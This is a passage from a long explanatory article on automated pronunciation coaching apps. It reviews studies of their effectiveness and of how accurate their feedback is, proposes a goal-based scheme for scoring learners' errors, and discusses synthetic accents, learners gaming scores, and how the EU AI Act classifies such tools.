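| Practice lasted 5 to 8 weeks | 4 | 1.01 |
| Practice lasted 9 weeks or more | 8 | 0.72 |

The effect size of 0.44 for practising alone is probably the most relevant figure for someone using a phone app. It means that a randomly chosen learner from the recogniser group would outscore one from the comparison group about 62% of the time.

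The contrasts between rows are less reliable than the overall effect because they compare different studies. Classes that practised in pairs may also have had keener teachers or easier tests. The low figure for short courses comes from only three studies.

Results also varied widely between studies. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread the meta-analysis estimated, roughly one in six would be below zero. The researchers checked for publication bias by comparing different kinds of publication and found no significant difference, but this check can't detect unpublished trials.

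Some of the variation depends on what the comparison group did. In a four-week trial with 28 Italian children, those who used a speech recogniser did not differ significantly from those who had ordinary lessons. Matching a teacher would be a good result for cheap software, but a trial this small could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

Small trials are common. *Computer-assisted pronunciation training for foreign language learning of grammatical features* describes one with 26 American students of Arabic, some of whom got automated feedback on a grammatical ending while the others had ordinary classes. If two groups of 13 differed by the average effect of 0.69, a simple comparison of their final scores would be statistically significant only about 40% of the time.

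It is also unclear how long learners should practise. The studies that Amrate and Tsai reviewed ranged from one 32-minute session to a 32-week course, and most of the durations are given in weeks rather than hours. Spring and Tabuchi (2022), in *The Role of ASR Training in EFL Pronunciation Improvement*, point out that this variety makes it hard to choose between long and intensive courses. A learner with fifty hours to practise can't tell from these figures how much they would improve. The pooled results also don't show whether learners keep their gains, which would require another test months later.

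### Better sounds and better understanding

A learner can get better at the vowel in "leave" without becoming easier to understand, for instance if they get it right in a drill and go back to "live" in conversation. Amrate and Tsai's review shows how seldom researchers have checked. It covers 30 studies from 1999 to 2022, 24 of them on English. A study can appear in more than one row here:

| What researchers measured | Studies (of 30) |
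|---|---|
| Accuracy of particular sounds, stress or intonation | 26 (87%) |
| Comprehensibility | 4 (13%) |
| Accentedness | 2 (7%) |
| Communicative competence | 2 (7%) |
| Overall pronunciation, without stated criteria | 2 (7%) |
| Intelligibility | 1 (3%) |

The one study of intelligibility had no comparison group and five participants, who trained for an hour. It can't support a general claim that software makes people easier to understand.

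All 30 studies used controlled practice, such as repeating a recording or reading aloud. Of the 26 that tested how people spoke, only seven tested any spontaneous speech. Learners who read "I think they want to leave here" can give their full attention to pronunciation, but in a job interview they also have to decide what to say.

Other pronunciation teaching has this gap too. Amrate and Tsai point out that Thomson and Derwing's 2015 review of pronunciation teaching in general found a similar emphasis on individual sounds. *Corrective feedback accuracy and pronunciation improvement* (Silpachai, Neiriz and colleagues, 2024) cites the same review for "less robust but still promising evidence" that teaching makes spontaneous speech easier to understand. None of the 17 software studies published up to 2015 measured comprehensibility, but four of the 13 later ones did.

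In a trial by Evers and Chen (2022), learners who practised with a dictation program did better than a comparison group on comprehensibility and in spontaneous speech, but not on accentedness. A researcher who measured only accent would have concluded that the program didn't work. The trial's results fit the pattern in the training studies that Saito reviewed.

Newer software could at least make unscripted speaking practice easier to provide. *Dialogue-based computer-assisted language learning systems for second language speaking development* (Hou and Min, 2025) describes systems ranging from reading exercises to role-plays, and generative AI that can hold a conversation over many turns. A coach could use such a conversation to test whether a learner still says "leave" correctly while thinking about something else.

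### When the feedback is wrong

Automated feedback is often wrong, so developers need to know how much error learners can tolerate. Silpachai and colleagues tested this with 30 Chinese speakers at an American university, who practised nine English sound contrasts in a session of 60 to 90 minutes. One was between the vowels of "leave" and "live", which they practised in phrases such as "six peaches".

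Learners read each phrase into a web page, which told them whether they had said each of two sounds correctly, had said the other sound instead, or had said something that matched neither. A listener with advanced training in phonetics made these judgements from another room, though the learners thought software was making them. For three of the nine contrasts between sounds, the computer passed on every judgement unchanged. For another three it changed one judgement in three at random, and for the last three it changed two in three. Every learner experienced all three levels of accuracy, and the researchers rotated the contrasts so that no level always had the easiest ones.

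Without knowing which was which, 27 native English speakers compared recordings from before and after the training. They picked the better example of the sound and said how confident they were, which gave a score from −4 (confident the earlier recording was better) to +4 (confident the later one was).

| Accuracy of feedback | Change on practised phrases | Change on new phrases | Learners' rating of its accuracy (out of 10) |
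|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.38 | 0.02 | 8.1 |
| 66% | 0.35 | −0.02 | 6.8 |
| 33% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 5.9 |

In a study by Silpachai and colleagues, learners improved almost as much with feedback that was right two-thirds of the time as with perfect feedback. When most of the feedback was wrong, they neither improved nor got worse. The researchers conclude that feedback only has to be "good enough". They cite a survey of 63 phoneme recognisers, whose accuracy averaged about 75%, which suggests that many systems meet that standard.

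Random errors do less harm because they partly cancel out. If a learner gets five judgements on the same sound, the majority will be right 79% of the time when each judgement has a two-thirds chance of being right, but only 21% of the time when each has a one-third chance.

A real coach's errors are often systematic. A coach with an American dictionary will reject an Irish "tink" for "think" every time. If a coach judges two sounds perfectly and always gets a third wrong, practising the third will never reveal the mistake, even though the coach's overall accuracy of 67% seems good enough. The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms of this kind, which are the ones that accent bias produces.

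Overall accuracy can also hide many false alarms. Suppose a learner says 100 sounds and mispronounces four, about the rate that experts marked in the speechocean762 recordings. A coach flags ten sounds, but only two are real errors. The coach judges 90 sounds correctly, missing two errors, but eight of its ten corrections are false alarms. Developers should therefore report how many corrections are false alarms, for each sound and each L1, instead of relying on a 66% threshold.

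The learners showed no clear gain on phrases they hadn't practised, even with perfect feedback. Someone who had improved on "six peaches" may have said "sweet kisses" just as before. Silpachai and colleagues reasonably suggest that the single session was too short and covered too many contrasts (nine). The results are also too uncertain to rule out a small benefit. But the experiment shows only that slightly unreliable feedback can improve particular phrases on the same day. The raters judged single sounds, so the experiment doesn't show that anybody became easier to understand.

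### Low scores and motivation

Learners may tolerate wrong corrections because they blame themselves. When a recogniser rejects a native speaker's "think", the speaker assumes the software is broken. Silpachai and colleagues' participants mostly pronounced *th* well, but when some of them received altered feedback that it was wrong, they practised it again before the next recording. Even the feedback that was wrong two-thirds of the time got an average accuracy rating of 5.9 out of 10.

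Learners' trust in the coach is useful when its corrections are right, but when they are wrong, conscientious learners may waste the most time because they take every correction seriously. People who already feel that others look down on their accent may be especially ready to believe the coach.

Feedback doesn't necessarily discourage people. Silpachai and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which students felt less anxious about speaking English when their teachers corrected them, and other researchers have found lower anxiety and stronger motivation among students who practise with recognisers. Learners can repeat a word to a machine many times without anyone losing patience or overhearing them. In a 2014 study by Shannon McCrocklin, Windows Speech Recognition encouraged learners to work independently even though they knew that it made mistakes. But some thought it was wrong too often and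 turned to other recognisers, such as Alexa.

These findings don't show what happens when scores stay low for months. Silpachai and colleagues paid participants for a single session, and students in a class usually have to finish the course. But app users can stop, as one of the Taiwanese students who practised with Google Assistant planned to do.

The target probably affects how often this happens. If a score measures closeness to native speech, most adults will stop improving well short of the top, however hard they work. A learner whose colleagues now understand them easily could still see 70% every evening and conclude that practice hasn't worked. A score based on how many words listeners understand would let that learner see the progress and decide whether to continue. It might also keep more people practising, but that is a guess, which a company could easily test by randomly assigning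 users one type of score or the other.

### What companies report

Companies have the data to answer many of these questions, but they publish little of it. ELSA says its internal studies show "statistically significant improvements in pronunciation accuracy after sustained practice", especially in sounds that non-native speakers often get wrong. With this claim, ELSA doesn't give the number of learners, the hours they practised or the size of the gain, or mention a comparison group. Statistical significance means only that chance alone would rarely produce such a result, so with hundreds of thousands of users, an improvement too small to hear could be significant.

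A study without a comparison group could greatly overstate an app's effect, because the measured gain would include improvement from attending classes, talking to people and getting used to the test. *The effects of AI-guided individualized language learning*, a meta-analysis of software for language learning in general, found an average gain of 1.18 standard deviations in studies that compared the same learners before and after. In studies that compared software users with people who had ordinary teaching, the users' advantage was 0.39. The two sets of studies involved different learners, so the software may not account for exactly a third of the gain.

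Companies can also make their products look more effective than they are by using the same score for practice and for measuring progress. After weeks of feedback, a learner may know how to say "leave" so that the app marks it green. BoldVoice's demonstration with Victor has a similar weakness, since the company scored him itself. A much better test of whether he had become easier to understand would be to have independent listeners transcribe recordings, from before and after the training, of sentences he hadn't practiced.

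## How to build a coach around a learner's goal

A nurse moving to Cork wants patients to understand instructions the first time. Software can't measure that directly, so a developer has to choose a substitute it can calculate, such as the share of words in a recording that listeners in Cork would write down correctly.

Each replacement loses something. People transcribing recordings can give their full attention, while a patient may be frightened or half asleep. A transcript doesn't show whether the patient trusts the nurse. The coach also has to predict what listeners would write, and will sometimes be wrong. Some goals can hardly be converted into a score. A learner who wants to stop feeling embarrassed on the phone might gain more from making phone calls than from raising any score.

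A coach that ignores the learner's goal usually teaches toward whatever accent its developers had data for. Developers can do better by making a few decisions explicitly.

### Asking about the purpose

It would be better for a sign-up screen to ask whom the learner talks to, and when somebody last misunderstood them, than to ask "American or British?", because a choice of accent doesn't show what the learner needs it for. The nurse might remember saying "fifteen" to a colleague who heard "fifty", which would be more useful to the coach than a preference for British English. Derwing's interviews with immigrants showed that many learners can't name their own pronunciation problems, so the coach should also test for them.

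Learners who want a particular accent should hear it before choosing it. The Viennese pupil who chose British English but mostly used American pronunciations might have noticed the mismatch after hearing both versions of "water".

The answers lead to a specification. Here are two for invented learners, the nurse and an actor preparing for an American role:

| Decision | Nurse | Actor |
|---|---|---|
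| Purpose | Have instructions understood the first time | Sound American on film |
| Listeners | Patients in Cork and colleagues from several countries | American viewers |
| Accents that count as correct | Irish, British, American and educated Indian English | General American |
| Importance of accent itself | None | High |
| Voices to imitate | Several clear speakers with different accents | One American speaker |
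| Final check | Listeners write down what they hear | Listeners guess where the speaker grew up |

### Which accents count as correct

The nurse's coach needs a dictionary with several pronunciations for each word, and should score the nurse's speech against the closest one. The experts who marked speechocean762 did something similar when they voted on which version of "fast" a learner had used. If the nurse leaves out the *r* in "here", the word matches the British entry and loses no points.

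Accepting more accents can also let harmful errors through. Many speakers in Singapore and Hong Kong pronounce "leave" and "live" alike, so a dictionary that covered their English would accept "live" for "leave". That pronunciation may cause no trouble in Singapore but still mislead a patient in Cork. Before adding an accent's pronunciations to the dictionary, a developer has to check whether the learner's listeners would mistake any of them for a different word.

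Current products offer simpler choices. ELSA advertises American, British, Australian and other accents, but doesn't say on its product page whether choosing one changes the model voice, the dictionary or the score. Speechace's dialect setting applies to scoring, but for English it covers only American and British. BoldVoice promotes only an American accent, which suits the actor better than the nurse. A customer can test an app by reading "here" without its *r* under both the American and British settings. If the app marks the *r* as missing both times, choosing British probably changed only the voice.

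### The cost of an error

The coach can then rank a learner's errors with one formula:

cost = P × H + A × P × D

- *P* is the probability that the learner's pronunciation differed from every accepted one.
- *H* is the harm to understanding, meaning the share of the chosen listeners who would misunderstand the word in that sentence because of the error.
- *D* is how noticeable the difference is to someone expecting the accent the learner wants, from 0 to 1.
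- *A* is how much the learner cares about accent. Setting it to zero removes the accent term.

A Goodness of Pronunciation score can help estimate *P*, but it isn't the probability of an error, so the developer has to check how often listeners confirm an error at each score. *H* has to come from listeners too, although the developer can use functional load for a first guess.

Suppose both learners say "I tink they want to live here" when they mean "leave", and both leave out the final *r*. All the numbers below are invented, and *H* is the same for both audiences to keep the example short:

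| Pronunciation | H | P for nurse | Nurse's cost (A = 0) | P for actor | D for actor | Actor's cost (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tink" for "think" | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| "live" for "leave" | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.04 |
| "here" without *r* | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

For example, the actor's penalty for "tink" is 0.9 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.74. If the coach corrects anything with a penalty above 0.10, the nurse gets one correction and the actor gets three.

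The nurse's dictionary could also list "tink" as a correct Irish pronunciation. The example omits this entry, but "tink" still falls far below the cutoff because it does so little harm. A missing entry therefore matters less here than in a coach that scores only distance from the dictionary.

Many learners will want a value of *A* between zero and one. Raising *A* from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the penalty for "tink" from 0.09 to 0.16, so the coach corrects the word instead of accepting it. Hardly anyone could guess what these settings mean, so the coach should show learners which words in their last recording it would have corrected at each one.

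Some misunderstandings also matter more than others. A patient who hears "live" instead of "leave" may ask what the nurse meant, but a colleague who hears "fifty milligrams" instead of "fifteen" could prepare the wrong dose. A developer could multiply *H* by a rating of how serious each misunderstanding would be. Nurses should supply those ratings, since engineers are unlikely to know which confusions are dangerous on a ward.

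The formula can cover wrong stress and badly placed pauses as well as wrong sounds, if someone has measured the harm they do. It works better for deciding what to practise first than for producing an overall score, because Munro and Derwing's Cantonese study casts doubt on adding up the errors in a sentence.

### When to correct

A cutoff based only on expected harm can produce many false alarms. Suppose the coach calculates only a 20% chance that the nurse said "live". The expected harm is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12, which is above the cutoff, so the coach would correct the word even though four out of five such corrections would be wrong.

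The developer can prevent this with a second rule, such as correcting a sound only when *P* is at least 0.5. When a possible error would be serious but *P* is low, the coach can prompt the learner to repeat the sentence without marking anything in red. The actor might choose a lower minimum, because a false alarm wastes a few seconds of practice, while a missed vowel error could end up in the film.

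### Voices to imitate

The actor can copy an American recording, but the nurse might also want to hear clear speakers with Indian accents. Many accents have few recordings, so a developer may have to synthesise the voices.

Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Accent Vector*, created accented speech without using accented recordings of L2 speakers. To get a Spanish accent in English, they took a speech synthesiser that works in many languages and trained it further on Spanish recordings, but labelled the language as English. They then subtracted the synthesiser's original weights, the numbers that determine its output, from the new ones. The differences represent the accent, and a developer can add back as much of it as needed:

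new weights = original weights + strength × accent differences

A strength of zero leaves the original synthesiser unchanged, and larger values give a stronger accent. Developers can also combine accents, for example to imitate a Spanish speaker who has lived in Britain for years. The extra training took eight hours on one graphics processor, so a small company could afford it.

A single strength control is a drawback for the nurse's purpose. Spanish doesn't distinguish the vowels of "leave" and "live", so a synthetic accent for a learner from Madrid may merge them, and turning the accent down would weaken harmless features along with this harmful one. Lertpetchpun and colleagues describe an earlier method that changes particular sounds by rule before synthesis. Someone with linguistic expertise has to write the rules for each accent, but the rules could keep "leave" distinct from "live"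 while preserving the rest of the accent.

The coach could also play a corrected version of the learner's own voice. *Disentangling segmental and prosodic factors to non-native speech comprehensibility* (2024) cites a 2003 system that taught Japanese word accents with feedback in the learner's voice. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech as Golden Speech Generator* (2024), synthetic speech of this sort scored 0.75 on an automatic measure of similarity to the L2 speakers' voices, compared with 0.51 for native speakers' recordings. A closer match may help learners hear the difference in pronunciation, because the voices differ less in other ways.

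Valdivia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Pronunciation Deviation Analysis Through Voice Cloning and Acoustic Comparison*, tried to detect errors by having a clone of each speaker's voice read the same text and measuring how much each word differed from the speaker's own version. The method judged 46% to 65% of words correctly for the four speakers. For three of them, giving every word the same verdict would have been more accurate. These results show that a coach shouldn't rely on the method to decide what to correct, although Valdivia and colleagues call its performance robust. The method also makes the clone's accent the standard, whether or not the learner chose it.

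A cloned voice could still be good to imitate. BoldVoice already lets users hear themselves with an American accent, but its only evidence here is the demonstration with Victor, and neither of the two studies trained any learners. BoldVoice could test the idea by randomly assigning users to imitate either their own converted voice or a coach's voice, then having independent listeners transcribe both groups' speech.

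### Checking the results

Both learners should record new sentences, ones they haven't practised, every few weeks. People similar to the intended listeners would hear these mixed with earlier recordings, without knowing which were which. If the nurse's coach detects fewer harmful errors but people in Cork still miss as many words as before, the developer has to revise the estimates of how much harm each error does.

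The developer also needs to compare groups of learners. *Beyond Native Norms* suggests a simple measure:

flag rate = sounds that the coach marks as wrong ÷ all sounds it checks

The detector in that experiment used the same cutoff for everybody, and its flag rates differed by up to 11 percentage points between first languages. Flag rates alone aren't enough to tell whether the detector was biased. Some groups may mispronounce more sounds, and even if the rates were equal, one group's flags could be mostly real errors and another's mostly false alarms.

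### Learners who practise for the score

Some learners who practise for a score will find ways to raise it without becoming easier to understand. If the coach scores only phonemes, for example, a learner can score well by pausing after every word.

Others will repeat a word until it turns green. Suppose a coach wrongly accepts a poor "leave" one time in five. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five poor attempts passes is

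1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The learner then moves on to the next word, even though the vowel hasn't improved. The coach could reduce this problem by testing the word again the next day, in a new sentence, and counting only the first attempt.

Companies are similarly tempted to relax the cutoff, because customers like to see their scores rise and this can raise everyone's overnight. A company therefore shouldn't compare scores from before and after a software change without accounting for that change.

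One customer quoted by ELSA reported that after three months with the app, Google Translate recognised their speech correctly "nearly 85% of the time", much more often than before. This independent check is better evidence than a higher ELSA score, because the learner wasn't practising to score well on Google Translate. However, Google Translate is still speech recognition software, and people might mishear different words.

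### Missing data and changing goals

For most combinations of accent and audience, nobody has measured how often each error causes a misunderstanding. A developer can start with an average from many groups of listeners and move toward local results as they come in:

estimated harm = (n × local result + k × general result) ÷ (n + k)

Here *n* is the number of local listeners, and *k* is how many local listeners the general result is worth, which the developer has to decide. Suppose 30% of listeners in general misunderstand "live" in the example sentence, but six out of ten in Cork do. If *k* is 20, the estimate is

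(10 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.3) ÷ (10 + 20) = 0.40

If 60 out of 100 listeners in Cork misunderstood it, the estimate would rise to 0.55. This method keeps a few unusual listeners from changing the coach's advice too much. While the local sample is small, the coach should tell the nurse that its advice is based mainly on data from other audiences.

Synthetic accents can help a developer train a recogniser for accents with few recordings. But they can't replace listeners' answers, because a synthesiser can produce an accent without showing which of its features people in Cork misunderstand.

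A learner's goal can also change. The nurse might move to Toronto or decide to imitate Irish English. If the coach has kept the earlier recordings, with the nurse's permission, it can rescore them under the new goal. Otherwise the scores on the nurse's progress chart could drop suddenly even though the nurse's speech hasn't changed. Some learners have two goals at once, like the student in Hartshorn's study who spoke more carefully with important people. They would need a separate setting for each goal, perhaps one for job interviews and one for friends.

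### When a school or employer pays

ELSA also sells to schools and businesses, whose goals may differ from their learners' goals. A call-centre manager could set *A* to 1 for the whole staff. Workers whom customers already understand would then spend hours practising an American *r*.

An employer can reasonably pay for training that the work requires, which for most jobs means helping workers be understood. If the employer wants workers to change their accents further, the app should show the workers that setting and who chose it. The employer shouldn't see individual practice scores, because people who know a manager is watching will tend to practise words they already say well, giving the coach less chance to correct the ones they don't.

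A school has a better reason to set one target accent for all its pupils if they take the same exam. But exam practice can be a separate mode of the coach. A pupil who loses marks for their accent in that mode should still be able to find out whether people understand them.

### A default for beginners

A page of settings would be a poor way to begin the first lesson. Many beginners don't know whom they will speak English with and can't yet tell accents apart. Too many choices might put them off before they start speaking.

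The coach therefore needs a default. A sensible one would accept several widely understood accents, set *A* to zero and use a single model voice to avoid confusion. At the start, the app could ask only whether the learner is preparing for a particular accent, role or exam. The actor would say yes and go straight to the detailed settings. Other learners could see those settings after a few weeks, when they have a better idea of what they want.

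The best argument for this default is that it wastes little effort if it turns out to be wrong. In the worked example, "live" is the most serious error for both learners, so an actor who began with the default would still work on something useful. A nurse who began with an American default might spend the first week on the *r* in "here", which patients in Cork don't need.

Most learners in the surveys said they wanted to sound native. Those who want an American accent can change the default in a few seconds, so it doesn't override their choice, as hiding the American option would.

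People often leave default settings alone, though, so the default accent would become the target for many users who never think about it. A company could publish how many people change it. It could also show a random half of new users a short explanation with recordings and see whether they choose differently from the rest.

### How the EU AI Act classifies a coach

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, including those meant to evaluate learning outcomes in education and vocational training. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this category to assessment that counts toward a grade or qualification, but not to feedback that only helps people learn. One of their examples, a pronunciation tool that suggests improvements in "intonation, rhythm, and accent", is not high-risk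 as long as educators don't use it to assess proficiency or decide grades that count toward a final evaluation.

The same coach can therefore fall on either side of the line:

| Intended use | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| A learner practises by choice, with no officially recognised certificate | Not high-risk |
| Students use the feedback only to improve | Not high-risk |
| A teacher uses the coach's reports to help decide final grades | High-risk |
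| A college uses scores to place students in course levels | High-risk |
| The app leads to a certificate that public authorities recognise | High-risk, unless an exception applies |
| An employer uses scores to evaluate job candidates or workers | High-risk, unless an exception applies |

A company can't necessarily avoid these duties with a disclaimer. In its summary *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), the law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies to take care with their advertising and contracts, because both help establish a product's intended purpose. ELSA advertises "internationally recognized certificates", so its classification could depend partly on whether public authorities recognise them.

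According to Wilson Sonsini, the main duties of providers of high-risk systems are to manage risks and quality, control their training data, keep technical documentation, give instructions to the organisations that use the system, register it in a public database and monitor it after release. None of these duties prescribes a target accent, so a company could comply with them and still sell a test that rewards American pronunciation, although the required documentation should make that harder to overlook.

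The duties don't apply to systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, set that date. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private college could therefore keep grading students with an old accent-biased scorer for years, as long as the scorer's maker doesn't significantly change its design.

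The details could also change. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by a German law firm, points out that the Commission's guidelines are still a draft with no formal timetable for adoption. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Most of the technical standards that would help companies show compliance are also unfinished. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated that month).

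Two other rules matter even for a coach that isn't high-risk. The July regulation lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and they follow safeguards. This gives a company a clearer legal basis for checking whether its coach treats ethnic groups differently. The AI Act also requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output as artificial, which could apply to a coach that creates model voices. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

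### What companies could disclose

The high-risk rules don't protect the nurse who practises alone at home, even if the coach produces many false alarms. Companies could voluntarily disclose more, and schools and employers could require them to do so before buying.

The most useful information would fit on one page: which pronunciations count as correct, what changes when a user selects an accent, which listeners' judgements the score predicts, what share of corrections are false alarms for speakers of each first language, and who can see a learner's scores.

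Outside auditors could then check the company's claims. They could set the accent setting to zero on ordinary user accounts, submit recordings in different accents that the named listeners understand equally well, and see whether the scores differ. The auditors would need to keep their recordings secret and replace them regularly, because a developer who had them could tune the coach to pass the test.
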